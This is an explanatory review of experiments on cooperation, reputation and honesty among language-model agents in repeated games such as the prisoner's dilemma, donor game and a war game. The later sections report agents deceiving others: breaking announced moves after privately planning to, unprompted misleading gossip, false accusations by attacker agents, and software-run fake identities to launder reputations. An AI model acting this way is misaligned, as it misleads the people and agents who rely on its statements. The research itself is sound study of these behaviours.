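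For each model, the researchers chose as an example the game in which reasoning did the most harm. Averaged over all models and games, cooperation fell from 77% to 50% with reasoning as the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, and from 75% to 60% without it. Reasoning seems to make the decline worse, but it is far from the whole cause. For the two GPT-OSS models, cooperation fell sharply in both conditions. Their developer trained them to reason before answering, so they may have done some hidden reasoning even in the condition without it.

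Without reasoning, some models mostly gave a default answer. Gemma contributed 0% of the time in the public goods game at almost every history length and cooperated almost 100% of the time in the traveler's dilemma, and the record of past play made hardly any difference in either game. With reasoning, it contributed 53% of the time in the public goods game even with 80 visible rounds. So reasoning can increase cooperation as well as reduce it, and an agent that looks immune to the curse may not be using its memory at all.

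The default also explains Gemma's low cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with no history. Gemma cooperated 99.9% of the time when it gave only its choice, but 2.7% of the time when it reasoned first, because its reasoning led it to defect despite an inclination to cooperate.

The no-reasoning results for three visible rounds look wrong. Gemma's contribution rate in the public goods game jumps from 0% to 79% with three visible rounds, then returns to 0% with five. Several other models show similar jumps, and the three-round values are close to those from the experiment with reasoning. The agents may have been reasoning in those runs by mistake.

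#### Training a model to look ahead

In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, which another model had scored for foresight, coherence and close reference to the history. With 80 rounds of history visible, the trained model cooperated almost all the time in every game.

| Mistral-7B, 80 rounds visible | Before training | After training |
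|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

Liu and colleagues chose the texts for their style of reasoning, not for the final move. But 98% of the texts in that style ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. It may even have learned only to write the label A0, which is the cooperative move in three of the four games, according to the appendix. In the traveler's dilemma, A0 is the lowest claim and A3 is the cooperative one, so the rise in that game is the best evidence that the model learned something more general. It was also the least reliable result, because 12% to 25% of runs collapsed into undercutting at some history lengths.

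Training a model on cooperative texts that don't involve thinking ahead would show which part of the training mattered. The trained agents played only copies of themselves, which almost never defected, so it would also help to pair the trained model with a partner that defects. If the model cooperates with everyone, the training has replaced its distrust with a general tendency to cooperate, without teaching it whom to trust.

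### Why do other experiments find no effect?

An earlier version of the study by Fontana and colleagues, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), compared how models played a 100-round game when given different amounts of its history. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at the same rate regardless of the amount. Llama 2 cooperated more when given the full history, the reverse of what the memory curse would predict. In a test where the sensible response was to keep defecting, it did so when given only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it drifted back to full cooperation after about 50 rounds, perhaps because it couldn't make use of such a long prompt.

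The type of partner probably explains much of the difference. Fontana and colleagues used programs as opponents. If a program defects 20% of the time whatever the model does, the last ten rounds and the last 100 contain about the same share of defections, so a longer history gives the model little new information. The program also doesn't retaliate, so the two sides can't get into a cycle of retaliation. In the Memory Curse study, each agent's defection entered its partner's record and could provoke another.

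An experiment that compared only two, three and four visible rounds could also easily miss a decline in cooperation that is obvious at 80. Averaged over the 28 settings, cooperation fell only from 77% with two visible rounds to 74% with three. But some agents cooperate much less after only a few more rounds become visible. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma dropped from 92% with two rounds to 85% with three and 36% with five. In Hishiki and colleagues' experiment with a hundred mobile agents, remembering a single encounter was enough to make cooperation collapse. Those agents had defections to remember from the start, so how often agents defect in the first place seems to matter at least as much as how much history they see.

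Short games can't show the effect of a long history. Until round 11, an agent that can see the last 80 rounds has the same information as one that can see the last ten. GPT-5.2's games averaged five rounds, and Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas lasted ten. Some newer models forgave a defection or two in these experiments, but the games were too short to show what the same models would do with a record of 80 rounds.

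Models differ in ways that are hard to predict. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B belong to the same family, but with 80 visible rounds, one cooperated 21% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the other 100%. In the trust game, both cooperated less than 10% of the time. A model's behavior in one game therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will handle a long history in another.

### Summaries and selective memory

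An agent's software could shorten the transcript the agent reads by deleting or summarizing old rounds, or by selecting only the relevant ones. Liu and colleagues leave these methods to future work, but their results suggest what effect each might have.

The simplest method is to keep only the last few rounds. In the trust game, this raised Gemma's cooperation rate from 9.5% to 51.2% without using false information. But the agent also forgets reliable evidence. If it remembers only two rounds, a partner who cheats every tenth round will usually appear to have a clean record.

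Software could also keep the cooperative rounds in an agent's history and delete the defections. This resembles the experiment with invented rounds, and it would probably raise cooperation for the same reason. But a partner who learned that the software deletes defections could defect without consequence. All the agents in that experiment played copies of themselves, so none of them was trying to exploit the false record.

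An honest summary would report both cooperation and defection, for example "your partner cooperated in 70 of the last 80 rounds". Li and colleagues gave their agents a similar summary, the partner's average return, and DeepSeek-R1 used it fairly well. However, a total leaves out the order of the rounds. A partner who defected only in the first ten rounds may have reformed, while one who defected only in the last ten may have stopped cooperating, yet both have the same total. In simulations by Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and their coauthors, players who remembered only totals gained little from a longer memory. A summary would need to give recent rounds more weight, as Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor does, or show when the defections happened.

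Agents can also write their own summaries, which include their interpretations as well as facts. Gemma's note in round 256 described its partner accurately, since the partner did keep defecting. But the note omitted that the partner was another copy of Gemma, which could have written the same note about the first copy.

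## Does reputation make language-model agents cooperate?

Reputation can make language-model agents cooperate, but the size of the effect depends on the form reputation takes. When six models could read a list of a stranger's recent moves, they cooperated somewhat more than in single rounds but much less than with a fixed partner. In two other experiments, agents could also gossip about each other, and most came close to full cooperation.

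### Six models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the simultaneous trust game, with the payoffs given earlier. The researchers prompted each agent to maximize its own points and gave the moves neutral names such as A0 and A1. Each agent answered with a probability for each move. The researchers ran every combination three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

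In one condition, agents played a single round. In another, they kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. In the other two, they met random new partners every round and saw a record of each one. The short record listed the partner's matches in the last three rounds. The long record added the matches that the partner's opponents had played before meeting the partner, and the matches that their opponents had played before that, all within the same three rounds. In a two-player game, the short record has three matches per agent and the long record has seven.

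In the repeated conditions, δ was 0.8. The researchers ran each game for 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance that a game with a random ending would reach it, because actually ending games at random would have made the results noisier. They then rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The table uses this scale for every game.

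| | Single round | Fixed partners | New partners, short record | New partners, long record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these scores equal cooperation rates, because each act of cooperation adds a fixed amount to the group's total. In the trust game, the two players earn 20 points between them if the first player invests and 8 if she doesn't, whatever the second player does. So the score is the share of rounds in which the first player invested, and a high score doesn't mean that the second player shared.

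Nearly all the cooperation in single rounds came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most games. The newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning, so any cooperation they showed in the repeated games must have come mostly from the repetition or the records.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested two arrangements that don't rely on agents' memories. Agents could hand their decision to a mediator whose rule everyone knew, or sign a contract that attached payments to each move. The average score was 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts.

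### Why the low scores are surprising

A selfish agent has as much reason to cooperate with changing partners as with a fixed one, if partners read the record and punish defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gains 1 point immediately, then loses an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points over three rounds of punishment, whether those rounds are with the same partner or three different ones.

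Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in all three repeated conditions. For the three-round records that the agents saw, however, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that nobody gains by being the first to defect; players might not want to punish a defector. The stronger guarantee, that punishing is also in each player's interest, covers fixed partners and long records only when the history goes back to the start of the game.

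The rule in the proof for short records is also fragile. A player cooperates only if every visible round ended in mutual cooperation, so a defection spoils the victim's record as well as the defector's. Suppose one partner in five defects half the time, and everyone else cooperates. A cooperative agent would be cheated in 10% of its rounds, so a record showing three rounds would be spoiled 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). When its record is spoiled, its next partner would defect on it, which would spoil that partner's record too.

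Agents could follow a more sensible rule, because the prompt that Tewolde and colleagues print shows both players' moves and points for each match, including who cheated whom. The short record appears to use the same format. If so, the limits that Clark and colleagues proved probably don't explain the low scores, because their proof applies to records that show only a player's own actions.

The low scores are consistent with the theory, because constant defection is also an equilibrium in every condition and the agents had no chance to agree on the cooperative equilibrium.

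People had a similar difficulty in Duffy and Ochs's Pittsburgh experiment, where students who saw each new partner's last move cooperated only 17% of the time. Compared with those students, the models made fairly good use of the records.

### How the agents responded to records

The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But Tewolde and colleagues found that agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

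No partner has a history in the first round, and every partner has one after that. Comparing partners without a history to partners who cooperated last round therefore also compares the first round with later rounds, by which time an agent may have been cheated itself. A partner who cooperated last round may also have defected in the two rounds before it. The comparison therefore does not establish that a good record counts against an agent. A cleaner test would show agents a partner with three cooperative rounds and a partner who had just joined, at the same point in the game.

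The records were often bad from the start. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Geminis free-rode or undercut at least half the time. The Geminis did badly by behaving differently. In the public goods game with short records, they earned 1.01 points a round, the least of the six models, while Qwen earned 1.22. With long records, the reasoning version of Gemini earned 0.95, less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by never contributing. If reputation had been working, the agents that contributed at the start would have earned more than the others.

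The researchers used GPT-5.2 to label the considerations in the agents' written reasoning. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in 58% of decisions in the condition with records, far more often than in any other condition. Some agents with fixed partners mentioned returning a favor or punishing a defection, but agents with changing partners didn't. These labels describe what agents wrote, which may not be what determined their moves.

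The researchers also varied the settings in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Rounds visible | δ | Fixed partner | New partners, short record | New partners, long record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Fixed partners did better than changing partners in every row, so that result seems reliable. The harm done by the long record is much less certain, because the long record did better than the short one in two of the five rows. Most of the difference between the two records' averages in the main experiment comes from the trust game.

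Tewolde and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents with records tended to do better when δ was lower, since a shorter future should make cooperation less attractive. The way they averaged the rounds may partly explain this. In a long game, the first three rounds carry 66% of the weight at δ = 0.7 but only 27% at δ = 0.9. If cooperation starts fairly high and then declines, the score will be higher at δ = 0.7 even if the agents behave identically at both values.

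### What happens when better-paid agents spread

An agent that earns more than others is likely to attract more users. To see where this would lead, Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those that did well against the current mix. At each of 1,000 steps, if one model earned a point more than another, its share grew by about 10% relative to the other's. The models didn't learn or change their behavior, because the calculation reused payoffs from games they had already played.

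With fixed partners, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. In the public goods game, the final population earned 1.497 of a possible 1.5 points per round. Qwen, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o would each have earned about 1.2 to 1.3 in that population, because the agents they met remembered free-riding and responded to it. In single-round games, the same process reduced the score from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o, the only model still cooperating, died out.

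The researchers didn't run this calculation for changing partners. It needs a payoff for each pairing of models, and agents that meet someone new every round don't produce one. We therefore don't know whether selection would restore cooperation when partners change. The public goods results give some reason for doubt, since the models that free-rode least in the first round earned the least, and selection would have reduced their numbers.

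### Agents that rate each other and choose partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a multi-agent system (MAS) in which agents form their own opinions of each other. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini started with no connections to each other. The prompt described ten as self-interested and willing to gain at others' expense, and the other ten as altruistic.

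After each encounter, an agent wrote short descriptions of its partner's reputation and its own, and gave each a score between −1 and 1. It then decided whether to stay connected to the partner and whether to gossip about the encounter to a third agent. The listener judged how credible the gossip was, based on the gossiper's reputation and on how much of the earlier gossip had seemed unreliable. It could then revise its opinion of the agent the gossip was about and cut its connection to that agent.

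Ren and colleagues tested agents in three situations. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the second, agents talked in pairs and decided whether to join a voluntary program to save electricity. In the third, one agent proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment, and after receiving the money, it could keep to the agreement or break it. The researchers ran each situation five times and compared the full system with versions missing some of its parts.

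| Cooperation rate in the last five rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy program | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The agents in the last row still had memories and a network of connections, so these together were not enough to sustain cooperation. Ratings accounted for most of the difference, and adding gossip to them raised cooperation by only a few points. Cooperation fell below 20% only in the version with neither ratings nor gossip, although Ren and colleagues write that this happened when they removed the ratings.

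RepuNet also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when agents ran on other models, from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The ten altruists can't fully explain the high cooperation rates. If all agents played equally often, the self-interested half must have cooperated at least 86% of the time for the average to reach 93%. On the same assumption, the altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time without ratings or gossip, so the description in their prompt didn't keep them cooperating. These limits would be looser if agents with few connections played less.

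Ren and colleagues mapped the connections between agents and found that cooperative agents formed dense clusters, leaving defectors at the edges. About 90% of the gossip by agents in the energy program was positive, a much higher share than is usually found in people's gossip. If most gossip is praise, a listener learns more about whom to seek out than whom to avoid, which may be one reason removing gossip did so little harm.

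A more serious problem is that the system tells agents what to value. Under the printed prompts, agents rate each other, and themselves, on traits such as trustworthiness and "inclination to help and cooperate with others". An agent that has just described its own willingness to cooperate may cooperate for that reason alone, without considering what others will think of it. Ren and colleagues could have tested for this by keeping the self-ratings but giving each agent another agent's ratings in place of its partner's. If cooperation stayed at 93%, reputations would not be sustaining it.

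### Public gossip among selfish agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues asked whether gossip would lead agents to cooperate even if none of them were altruists. They also objected to two features of a donor game that Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran over generations of agents in 2024. The game had a fixed number of rounds, so purely selfish agents had no reason to give, and the agents got their information about each other from a central source.

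In the main test of the ALIGN system, agents played the donor game and never met the same partner twice. Each agent alternated between the donor and recipient roles and was prompted to maximize its own long-term payoff. After each decision, the recipient sent a message about the donor to all the other agents, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Agents could read all earlier messages before deciding whether to give, and they wrote reflections on how to do better.

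Giving is in an agent's interest when the weight it puts on the next round is at least *c*/*b*, the cost of giving divided by its benefit, as in image scoring with every label visible. Zhu and colleagues set that weight at 0.99. They conclude that, without gossip, selfish agents should always refuse to give.

The table shows how often agents gave in the version with no final round.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
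|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Six of the eight models never gave without gossip, so a general disposition to be generous can't explain why they gave with it. Each figure averages only five runs, and the last three rows are the least certain, with standard errors between 16 and 24 percentage points. The games were also short. An agent's score is its gifts minus its refusals, and scores run from −4 to +4, so each agent made only four decisions per run. It is unclear whether cooperation would last for fifty rounds, especially since long histories have damaged it in other experiments.

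Zhu and colleagues also ran games with a known last round, where giving can't be an equilibrium even if everyone sees everything. The models they class as reasoning models mostly refused to give, with or without gossip, while some chat models gave generously. Reasoning models also gave less when the researchers reduced the weight on future payoffs. This suggests that stronger reasoning makes agents more responsive to incentives, not simply more selfish. In the table, however, DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved almost identically with its reasoning on and off, so the distinction between the two kinds of model seems less important there.

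#### Defectors and false gossip

In one test, the researchers added an agent that always refused to give and never gossiped. The other agents gave to it less often as more of them met it and reported what it had done. This is good evidence that they used the messages to tell recipients apart, which a high overall rate of giving can't show.

In a harder test, two attackers refused to cooperate with anyone, praised each other and accused honest agents of refusing. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues report that the more capable agents checked the messages against their own experience and discounted accusations that didn't fit. Two liars are a small threat when everyone else reports honestly, and the test doesn't show how many it would take to make the messages useless.

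Some agents also made misleading statements without being told to, occasionally praising a donor who had refused or criticizing one who had given. Cooperation in the main tests stayed high despite this. Reasoning models usually criticized donors who refused, while chat models tended to describe refusals neutrally.

#### Whose reputation matters

The reasoning version of DeepSeek gave in 100% of its decisions. In the first round, nobody had yet said anything about anyone, so it can't have been responding to a recipient's good record. Zhu and colleagues quote reflections in which cooperative agents explain that giving will earn them a good reputation and lead others to give to them. These agents were apparently thinking about their own reputations from the start.

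As in image scoring, such an agent trusts later donors rather than its recipient. At first it has no evidence to support that trust, because no agent has yet shown that it reads the messages. As with Gemma-3-12B in the prisoner's dilemma, the description of the game changed the first move, and evidence about particular partners could matter only after that.

### Why do the results differ?

The experiments differ in too many ways for any single comparison between them to settle whether reputation makes language-model agents cooperate. The table lists the main differences and the cooperation rates in each study's version of the prisoner's dilemma or donor game.

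| | Tewolde and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents learn about a partner | List of recent moves | Own rating of the partner, and gossip | Public messages that report and judge |
| Can agents avoid a partner? | No | Yes | No, but a donor can refuse to give |
| Does the prompt suggest a norm? | No | Yes, through the traits to rate | Partly, through the tones of praise and blame |
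| Who plays | Six different models | Copies of one model, half described as altruistic | Apparently copies of one model |
| Cooperation without reputation | 10% | 9% | 0% to 36% |
| Cooperation with reputation | 36% to 41% | 93% | 60% to 100% |

#### Moves or verdicts

An agent that reads a list of moves has to work out what kind of partner it is facing and guess how others will read its own list. Suppose Alice is about to defect on Bob because he defected on Carol. Her reputation won't suffer if later partners see this as fair punishment, but it will if they see only a defection. In the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, she can't find out which way they will see it. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the agents may have struggled partly because they couldn't agree on a norm for interpreting histories. Contracts and mediators are easier to use because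 an agent can see directly how they change its options.

The simulations by Pires and colleagues, who also tested how language models judge donors, support the same warning. In them, a norm close to stern judging failed when observers kept their own labels. Agents that each interpret a raw history are in the same position as those observers, even though they all see the same facts.

The best evidence on this point is an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip with a signal of 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents had no agreed meaning for the signals. It was higher when the prompt said that 1 was positive and 0 negative, though several models still cooperated less than with full messages. The game and the models were the same in each case, so the agreed meaning must have mattered. What full messages add is less clear. Agents might use them to explain why a refusal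 was justified, or reading criticism might itself remind agents to cooperate.

Agents' ratings of each other can help even when they are kept private. RepuNet's agents kept their own ratings and did almost as well without gossip. However, they met the same partners repeatedly and could often rely on their own experience, so the result is weaker evidence about reputation among strangers than readers might expect from the paper's title.

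#### Choosing and refusing partners

RepuNet is the only one of the three systems in which agents could leave a partner and look for a better one. This should help, given what Clark and colleagues proved about leaving partners. Hishiki and colleagues' mobile agents, which cooperated most when they had no history, had a similar option. Neither experiment compared agents that could leave with agents that had the same information but couldn't leave, so the size of the effect is unknown.

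The four games that Tewolde and colleagues used offer some indirect evidence. Records helped most in the trust game, where a first player who doubts her partner can keep her money without hurting anyone else. They helped less in the prisoner's dilemma and even less in the public goods game, where an agent that withholds its contribution to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player. Records didn't help in the traveler's dilemma, where the agents mostly undercut each other from the first round.

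#### One bad agent among many

Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models that behaved differently. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which move was best and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". When partners are fixed, an erratic agent disrupts only the games it plays with them. When partners change every round, every agent eventually meets it and must also decide how to treat the agents it has cheated. The researchers suggest that a few uncooperative agents could "poison the well".

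Zhu and colleagues present their results one model at a time, so an agent in the main tests was apparently playing copies of itself. Copies are likely to interpret a message and respond to it in the same way, which gives them much of the agreement that strangers lack. Tests with one or two attackers show that cooperation can survive a few agents that always defect. The tests don't cover a group in which half the agents come from another developer and judge refusals by a different standard, which would be closer to most real marketplaces.

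An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same six models and four games as Tewolde and colleagues and changing only the record. One group would see the list of moves, as before. A second would see a good or bad label, which a program would assign by a fixed rule such as simple standing, and the prompt would include the rule. A third would see the label without the rule. If the second group cooperated much more than the other two, the models' difficulty would be in agreeing on what a record means. If all three cooperated about equally, the mix of models would be the more likely cause.

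## What makes a reputation record misleading?

Alice can rely on Bob's record only if it describes the same agent, is true, and predicts what he will do next. Most of the experiments described so far met the first two conditions because each agent kept one name throughout and the researchers' software reported its moves correctly. In an open market, a cheat may be able to change its name, and nobody guarantees that the reports are true.

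### Dropping a bad name

A bad record doesn't deter anyone who can discard it without penalty. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how this affects cooperation. Players meet random partners for a prisoner's dilemma and can look up everything that happened under a partner's current name. Each payoff is one point lower than the corresponding payoff used here (3, 2, 1 and 0). At the start of any round, a player can take a new name without losing points and become indistinguishable from a newcomer.

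If names are permanent, players can cooperate with newcomers and defect only on partners who broke the rules in the last round. This is an equilibrium whenever δ, here the chance that a player stays for another round, is at least one half. It is no longer an equilibrium if players can change their names at will, because a player who defects and takes a new name every round is always treated as a newcomer, and earns 3 points a round instead of 2.

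The community can respond by putting newcomers on probation. Suppose that δ is 0.8 and that a newcomer replaces each player who leaves, so one player in five is new. Established players cooperate with each other but defect on newcomers, who must cooperate with them for one round to earn a good name. Two newcomers defect on each other. An established player can expect 11 points over the rest of the game and a newcomer only 9. If Bob cheats an established partner, he gains 1 point but has to start again as a newcomer if he stays. He loses an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points that way, so he has no reason to cheat.

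This lowers players' average from 2 points a round to 1.8. The loss is smaller when few players are new, and at δ = 0.99 the average is 1.99.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population, no equilibrium does significantly better than distrusting newcomers if players occasionally make mistakes or a few of them are malicious. Without mistakes or malicious players, the community could trust newcomers except after a round in which an established player had defected. But in a population of a thousand where 1% of moves are mistakes, almost every round would include a defection.

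If new names cost money, players can trust newcomers from the start. At δ = 0.8, Bob gains 1 point by cheating and has an 80% chance of needing another name, so any fee above 1.25 points makes cheating unprofitable. The fee only moves money from one person to another, whereas a slow registration process wastes everyone's time. But people who expect to gain less than the fee won't join.

Friedman and Resnick's other solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted provider gives each person one anonymous name per community and never replaces it. People keep their privacy but can't discard their record by taking a new name, as long as the provider can tell who has already applied.

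### Copies, extra names and updates

Limiting software agents to one name each is harder, because one operator can run thousands of them. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that software can also create, run and coordinate the extra identities. Security researchers call such false identities Sybils. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that current identity systems can't reliably distinguish AI agents from people.

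An operator with enough names may avoid the losses of probation. Its agents can trade with each other until they all have clean records, and the operator can then cheat under one name at a time. The agents can also review each other favorably.

Copying an agent makes it less clear whose behavior its record describes. Two copies with the same model and instructions should behave alike, so one copy's record is good evidence about the other. But the same model can behave very differently with other instructions, as Ou and colleagues found when they changed the persona in the prompt. Each record therefore needs to be tied to a particular combination of model and instructions.

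An update creates the opposite problem, because the agent changes but keeps its name. An agent that switched from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated far less in Affonso's comparison, would keep its old reviews. Those reviews could mislead Alice for a long time if she gives old evidence full weight.

If a registry started a new record after every update, operators could erase bad reviews with a trivial change. A safer rule would give good reviews less weight after an update and keep bad ones at full weight. This would be unfair to a developer who had fixed the fault behind the bad reviews, because they would have to earn a good record again.

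### Do agents lie less when others remember?

A record can also be false. People sometimes lie in reviews, though most of the agents in the ALIGN experiment coped with two liars. People also sometimes withhold bad reviews. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay users hesitated to leave negative feedback in case they got some in return. After one sale went wrong, the seller sent the buyer more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. Even honest observers can disagree about what a player deserves, as happened with private labels.

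An agent's statements about its own plans are easier to check, because others soon see what it does. Two experiments in 2026 used this to measure lying.

#### Threats and promises in a war game

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) put 20 GPT-5 mini agents in a war game of up to 40 turns. Each agent had industry and an army, could see the strength of about five neighbours, and could attack one of them per turn to steal industry. Industry and armies used up a shared stock of natural resources, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could replenish the stock.

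Each turn, agents could announce whom they would attack next, if anyone. In some runs the prompt explicitly allowed them to lie, and in some it also summarized how truthful each neighbour had been.

Agents contradicted 44% of their announcements when they had no permission to lie and 65% when they had it. Bhandary and colleagues count every contradiction as a lie. This probably overstates dishonesty, since an agent may have changed its mind when its neighbours' strength changed. Most contradictions were empty threats or attacks on a different target from the one announced. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of announcements.

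When agents could see their neighbours' past truthfulness, the overall rate of lying hardly changed, but broken promises of peace became even rarer. The agents also preserved more resources and survived more often.

| | Natural resources left | Agents surviving |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie, no memory | 40% | 26% |
| No permission to lie, memory | 54% | 32% |
| Permission to lie, no memory | 46% | 40% |
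| Permission to lie, memory | 61% | 47% |

Bhandary and colleagues suggest that reputation makes lies less effective, but their results don't establish this because they compare whole populations, not what happened after individual lies. Outcomes also improved when agents were allowed to lie, so better outcomes aren't a sign that lies were failing. The resources ran out in 13% of runs without memory and 0% with it. These percentages fit 4 out of 30 runs and 0 out of 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

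#### Announcements before each round

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds, and repeated each setting 20 times. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced its move to the others, and then chose what to do. After each round, it gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short explanation. The software added these scores and explanations to the agent's next planning prompt.

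In the settings where agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans already included the deception more than 90% of the time.

Shi and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and game, in groups whose agents all used the same model. They did not run a version without memory, but the first round is a reasonable substitute. Judging by the printed prompts, only the trust notes carried over between rounds, so an agent without them would have faced the first round again each time. Between the first round and the last, the share of broken announcements fell by more than 10 percentage points in ten combinations, rose by more than 10 in one, and changed little in the other seven. Memory therefore often reduced lying, though the notes could describe moves as well as lies, and a record of either might have caused the change.

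More honesty didn't always mean more cooperation. The table shows two of the games. In the public goods game, each player had five tokens to keep or contribute. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each person gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. The cooperation rates are derived from the average payoffs.

| Model and game | Announcements broken, first round | Last round | Cooperation, first round | Last round |
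|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, public goods | 100% | 8% | 0% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, public goods | 89% | 90% | 40% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, diner's dilemma | 100% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, diner's dilemma | 96% | 98% | 96% | 100% |

In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 stopped lying but contributed almost nothing, so it had only become honest about free-riding. Claude became more honest and also contributed more. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They almost always cooperated, but they gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, close to the minimum.

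Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points a round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Both gaps lasted for all ten rounds, despite the notes. Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other models treat them as nonbinding.

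Lies can't fully explain why the Llama agent cooperated with partners that exploited it. The payoffs imply that the GPT-5.2 and Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time. Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, yet GPT-5.2 had a deception rate of 79% and Claude only 14%. Llama therefore cooperated more often with partners that usually told it the truth about their plans to exploit it.

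Its trust in the Claude agents even rose, from an average of 2.1 in the first five rounds to 3.3 in the last five. The scale defined a 5 as "reliably follows through", and the Claude agents did follow through on their announcements to defect. If Bob has a high score of this kind, Alice can believe what he says he will do, but she still has to check whether he is announcing cooperation or defection.

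### Good conduct when little is at stake

An accurate record of the right agent can still mislead if the next situation is different. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 did what it had announced all 1,000 times in a game where the group's reward depended on whoever put in the least effort. Nobody could gain by misleading the others in that game. In the volunteer's dilemma, where each player hopes somebody else will make a sacrifice, Claude broke 62% of its announcements.

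*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes separate reputations for different types of task, since an agent that is good at reviewing code may be bad at creative writing. But separate records leave less evidence in each, and they don't help if the stakes change within a task.

Suppose Bob sells a service for $10 an order. His good record earns him $1 more per order than he would make without it, and after each order there is a 99% chance of another. He can expect 99 more orders, so the record is worth $99 to him. If he takes payment for an order and delivers nothing, he gains at most $10 and loses that $99. He therefore fills 50 orders honestly even if he is completely selfish. Alice, who started from a neutral prior of (1, 1), now thinks there is a 51/52, or 98%, chance that he will deliver.

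She then places an order for $500. Bob can gain up to $500 by cheating her, far more than his record is worth to him, so he keeps the money. The 98% was a good estimate for $10 orders but didn't apply to this one. This is another way to build a reputation and then exploit it, and it works even if the record is complete and permanent. If Bob can also start again under a new name, he loses even less, because he only has to rebuild his record.

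Alice could protect herself by splitting the job into 50 orders of $10 and paying for each only after Bob has delivered the one before. If the job can't be split, she could ask him for a deposit that he forfeits if he cheats. The deposit and the record together must be worth at least $500 to him, so he needs to put down at least $401. Somebody also has to hold the deposit and decide whether he delivered.

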